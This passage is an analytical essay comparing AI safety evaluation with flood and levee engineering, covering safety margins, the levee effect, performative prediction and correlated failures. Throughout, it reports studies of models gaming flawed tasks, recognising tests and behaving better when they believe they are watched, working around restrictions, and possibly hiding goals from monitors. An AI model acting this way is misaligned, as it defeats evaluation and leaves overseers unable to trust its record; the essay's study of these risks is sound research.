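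Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it would take six more generations to reach the most dangerous capabilities, so the waiting periods would total 84 days. Lifland also wants a longer period but thinks 14 days is useful practice.

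Whether 14 days is long enough depends partly on how quickly evaluators can find problems. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the incident from January 2026, although a team looking for such behaviour from the first day might have found it much sooner. The commitment also sets no standard that the model has to meet before the wait ends. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, a government agency could extend the wait substantially and, if it had access to the evidence, base the length on what evaluators found.

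## Where does the comparison with rivers and dams fail?

The comparison is weakest on safety margins and tests. Building a levee higher adds a safety margin against larger floods, but making an AI system more capable can increase the harm it does if it has the wrong goal. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas measuring a river doesn't change how it flows. Other differences matter less than they seem to, and some of the engineers' advice is easier to follow in AI because developers can repeat experiments.

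### Why capability is not a safety margin

Three extra feet of levee can cover the error in a flood estimate because a higher levee stops every flood that a lower one would. Extra capability protects against capability failures in much the same way, but it also helps an agent pursue a proxy goal. If the purchasing agent is pursuing the lowest quote, training it to find obscure suppliers will probably lead it to buy more bad parts.

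Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If, hypothetically, better training halved the attempts but greater skill tripled the share that succeeded, successful attempts would rise by 50%.

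In the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), Anthropic gave three reasons for the higher risk, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, it often works in ways an ordinary user finds harder to follow, and people give it more autonomy and check it less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would.

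Training a model to be more capable can also make it try to cheat more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The later model in each pair exploited flawed tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. In one task, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Part of the increase may come from skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The study also measured specification gaming, where the score itself is wrong, rather than how often models learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. And a high rate of cheating isn't inevitable at a given level of skill, because rates varied widely between companies' models, with Claude models the lowest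 and Grok 4 the highest.

So the engineering advice has to change. A developer can still put a margin on the limits around a system, such as a spending limit far below what the company could afford to lose. That limit works whatever the agent's goal is, provided the agent can't get around it. But Anthropic warns that Mythos Preview's skill in software and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. Water also gets through weak points in a levee, but it doesn't get better at finding them, as AI models can with each new release.

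### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can now often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no such ability until recently but came close to American ones within a few months.

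Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor way to find out whether it has detected a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between tests and ordinary conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a test of honesty contained no sign that the model had detected the test.

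It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between the two, though it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one model. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models putting on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted it substantially in the other.

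Other results do suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

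Anthropic's audit of the related model Mythos 5.2 suggests that the issue extends beyond one task. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

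Engineers can estimate how inaccurate a streamgage is and widen a safety margin to allow for it. Nobody can estimate equally well how inaccurate test results are when a model recognises that it is being tested. Running more of the same tests wouldn't reduce this error. The error could be largest where the stakes are highest, if the most dramatic scenarios are the easiest to recognise as tests.

Evaluators have already discarded results because models recognised the tests. Anthropic declined to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo Research says on its *Scheming research* page that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues describe what is probably the same case, in which an outside evaluator thought the model mentioned being tested too often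 for the results to be reliable.

This weakens the advice to choose test scores as signposts and strengthens the case for monitoring after release. But monitoring doesn't fully avoid the problem, since a model might also notice when it is being monitored.

### The levee effect

Engineers are used to systems that change their own surroundings, because levees do this. Flood protection tends to draw building onto the floodplain, so a flood that gets past the levee causes more damage. This is called the levee effect. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates its size by comparing changes in housing development after new levees with changes in areas without them. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%, and the effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time.

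To see what an effect of this size could do, suppose a floodplain has 1,000 homes and a 2% annual chance of flooding, and a levee would cut that chance to 0.5%. Builders would add 20 homes a year without the levee and 30 with it.

| After 40 years | Homes | Annual chance of a flood | Average homes flooded per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,800 | 2% | 36 |
| Levee, no extra building | 1,800 | 0.5% | 9 |
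| Levee and extra building | 2,200 | 0.5% | 11 |

The levee is still well worth having in this example, because the extra building cancels only a small part of its benefit. But a flood that overtops it reaches 400 more homes. Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019) likewise warn in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management* that the levee effect causes the most trouble when levees fail.

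Public policy can limit the effect. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* examines thousands of American levee systems using about 70 years of land-use data. Urban growth sped up more behind levees than in the surrounding counties, especially in the central and western states, but regulation may since have reversed this.

The engineers' experience carries over well to the levee effect, which AI developers may also face. According to the Mythos Preview system card, the model's reliability led Anthropic to use it quite broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than it had given earlier models. If people respond to fewer failures by checking less, the remaining failures will go further before anyone stops them. A company estimating an agent's risk should therefore assume the supervision the agent will have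 after a year of good results, which may be much less than it had in the trial.

### Stable is not the same as optimal

A deployed model can also change the data it later receives, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two things a developer might mean by a good model in this setting. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, and Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D.

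- A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). It does best on the data that its own deployment produced.
- A model θ_O is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)). It does best when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

The two can differ a great deal. Suppose the purchasing agent can buy the cheapest parts with or without inspecting samples. Inspection adds $5 to each order, and its only benefit is that suppliers gradually make better parts once they know about it. The table shows the average cost of an order, including the cost of faulty parts.

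| Policy | Suppliers used to no inspection | Suppliers used to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheapest | **$100** | $75 |
| Buy the cheapest and inspect | $105 | **$80** |

The costs in bold are the company's long-run costs, which are lower if the agent inspects the parts. But on the data from either column, inspecting looks like a waste of $5. If the agent's developers retrain it on recent orders, it will stop inspecting, the parts will get worse, and the cost will settle at $100. Retraining it again won't make it resume, because inspecting will still look like a waste on the new data. Buying without inspection is therefore the only policy that is stable under retraining, although it costs $20 more than inspecting.

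Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradicts it. Good learning methods don't avoid this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously converge to stability, however deployment changes the data. The proof covers any method whose average regret falls to zero, where regret is how much worse the method does than the best single model for the data that actually arrived. The agent that never inspects has no regret in this sense, because it never receives data from the market that inspection would have created.

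Stability can still be valuable. For instance, when language models learn from text that earlier models wrote, the feedback loop may become unstable, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise it. But a developer who sees that retraining no longer changes a model has learned only that the model is stable. To find out whether another policy would be better, the company would have to try it long enough for suppliers to respond.

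Towns can get stuck in the same way. If officials weigh each proposal to raise a levee against the value of the homes already behind it, they may find every increase worthwhile, even if it would have been cheaper never to build there. The tree-harvesting agent had a reason to change because its reward collapsed, but a stable policy produces no such warning.

### Speed and shared failures

AI models change much faster than rivers. Apollo Research lists seven OpenAI models it assessed between August 2025 and July 2026. A hydrologist can add this year's flood to a century of flood records, but evidence about one model applies only partly to the next. In its April risk report, Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than usual. It attributed the higher risk rating in its August report to greater uncertainty after incidents in its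 cybersecurity evaluations.

Adaptive planning can still work when conditions change quickly, because the margin of warning that planners need is the rate of change multiplied by the lead time. If conditions changed 100 times as fast as they do on the Thames but the company could respond 1,000 times as fast, it would need only a tenth of the margin. Switching back to an older model may well be that fast, but hiring buyers, designing new tests and passing laws take longer, so the advice to start slow responses early is even more important for AI.

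Many copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same purchasing agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. The expected number of failures is 10 whether or not the copies fail independently. But if p is the chance that each of n copies fails and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

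√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With no correlation, the standard deviation of monthly failures is about 3, and a month with 30 failures would be extremely rare. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 32. If the correlation were perfect, there would usually be no failures, but in one month in 100 all 1,000 copies would fail. An insurer or a reserve of human buyers could cope with 10 failures far more easily than with 1,000.

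Floods are correlated too, since one storm can overtop several levees. But a storm covers a limited area, while copies of a model can encounter the same kind of misleading quote anywhere in the world.

Adding backups, as engineers do, also helps less when the backups make the same mistakes as the original. Suppose the agent makes a bad choice in 2% of orders. An independent reviewer that missed 10% of the bad choices would leave them in 0.2% of all orders. If the reviewer were another copy of the same model and missed 90%, bad choices would remain in 1.8% of all orders.

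Using another company's model should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Li and colleagues had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge real conversations produced by one another. All six tended to judge the conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and they rated their own family's conversations much as they rated the others. The shared bias is evidence of a shared error in one kind of judgement, but it doesn't show that different companies' models would share a wrong goal.

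One advantage of identical copies of a model is that once developers have a reliable correction for one, they can apply it to all of them, whereas engineers have to repair levees one at a time.

### Experiments that hydrologists cannot run

AI developers can deliberately create the conditions that worry them, whereas hydrologists, as Milly and colleagues point out, have no second planet to experiment on. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and Brown and Young trained 108 agents.

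*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method for testing a large language model before release. The method takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and has the unreleased model respond in the recent model's place. The test situations are then about as varied as real ones and should be harder for the model to recognise as tests. Hydrologists can't do the equivalent with a real river, because they would have to rerun last century's weather over next century's landscape.

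The replay may still be recognisable as a test. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the earlier messages still carried traces of the model that had written them, and those traces affected how test-like the conversation seemed. The researchers recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which a developer replaying its own records can usually do. Recorded conversations also contain few of the tasks that a model will be given a year later.

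Even with these limits, the ability to experiment strengthens the advice to test a system in contrasting conditions. An engineer who relies on a single record often has no alternative, but an AI developer can usually test on data unlike the training data.

### Does the comparison mislead?

The comparison is weakest for a model that understands its situation and has reasons to hide its goal. A flood plan assumes that a river doesn't behave differently because it is being monitored. If a model could recognise when its developers were watching, it could behave well at those times, and no signpost would reach its trigger. The signposts might then do harm by making the developers more confident. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this is very hard to avoid, because developers need data from real deployment to validate any measure of whether a model recognises tests.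 For such a model, fraud investigation may be a better guide than dam engineering.

A system can also fail dangerously without hiding anything. The CoinRun agent was unaware of being tested, but its developers would still have been wrong to trust its training record. Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview had no dangerous coherent goals, and that its worst behaviour mostly came from trying to complete difficult tasks. Hsu and Arnesen's models even behaved better in real use than in tests. If these findings are typical, many current failures are more like the failure of a levee built from an unrepresentative record than like fraud. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk make this conclusion less certain.

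Engineers' warnings about short and unrepresentative records apply at least as strongly to AI. If a system has never been observed in situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour, its record can't show which goal it has, whether or not it is hiding anything. Engineers' reassurances are less transferable, because a model may have passed its tests by a wide margin only because it recognised them, whereas a levee that has passed inspection and has three feet to spare is probably safe against the flood it was designed for.
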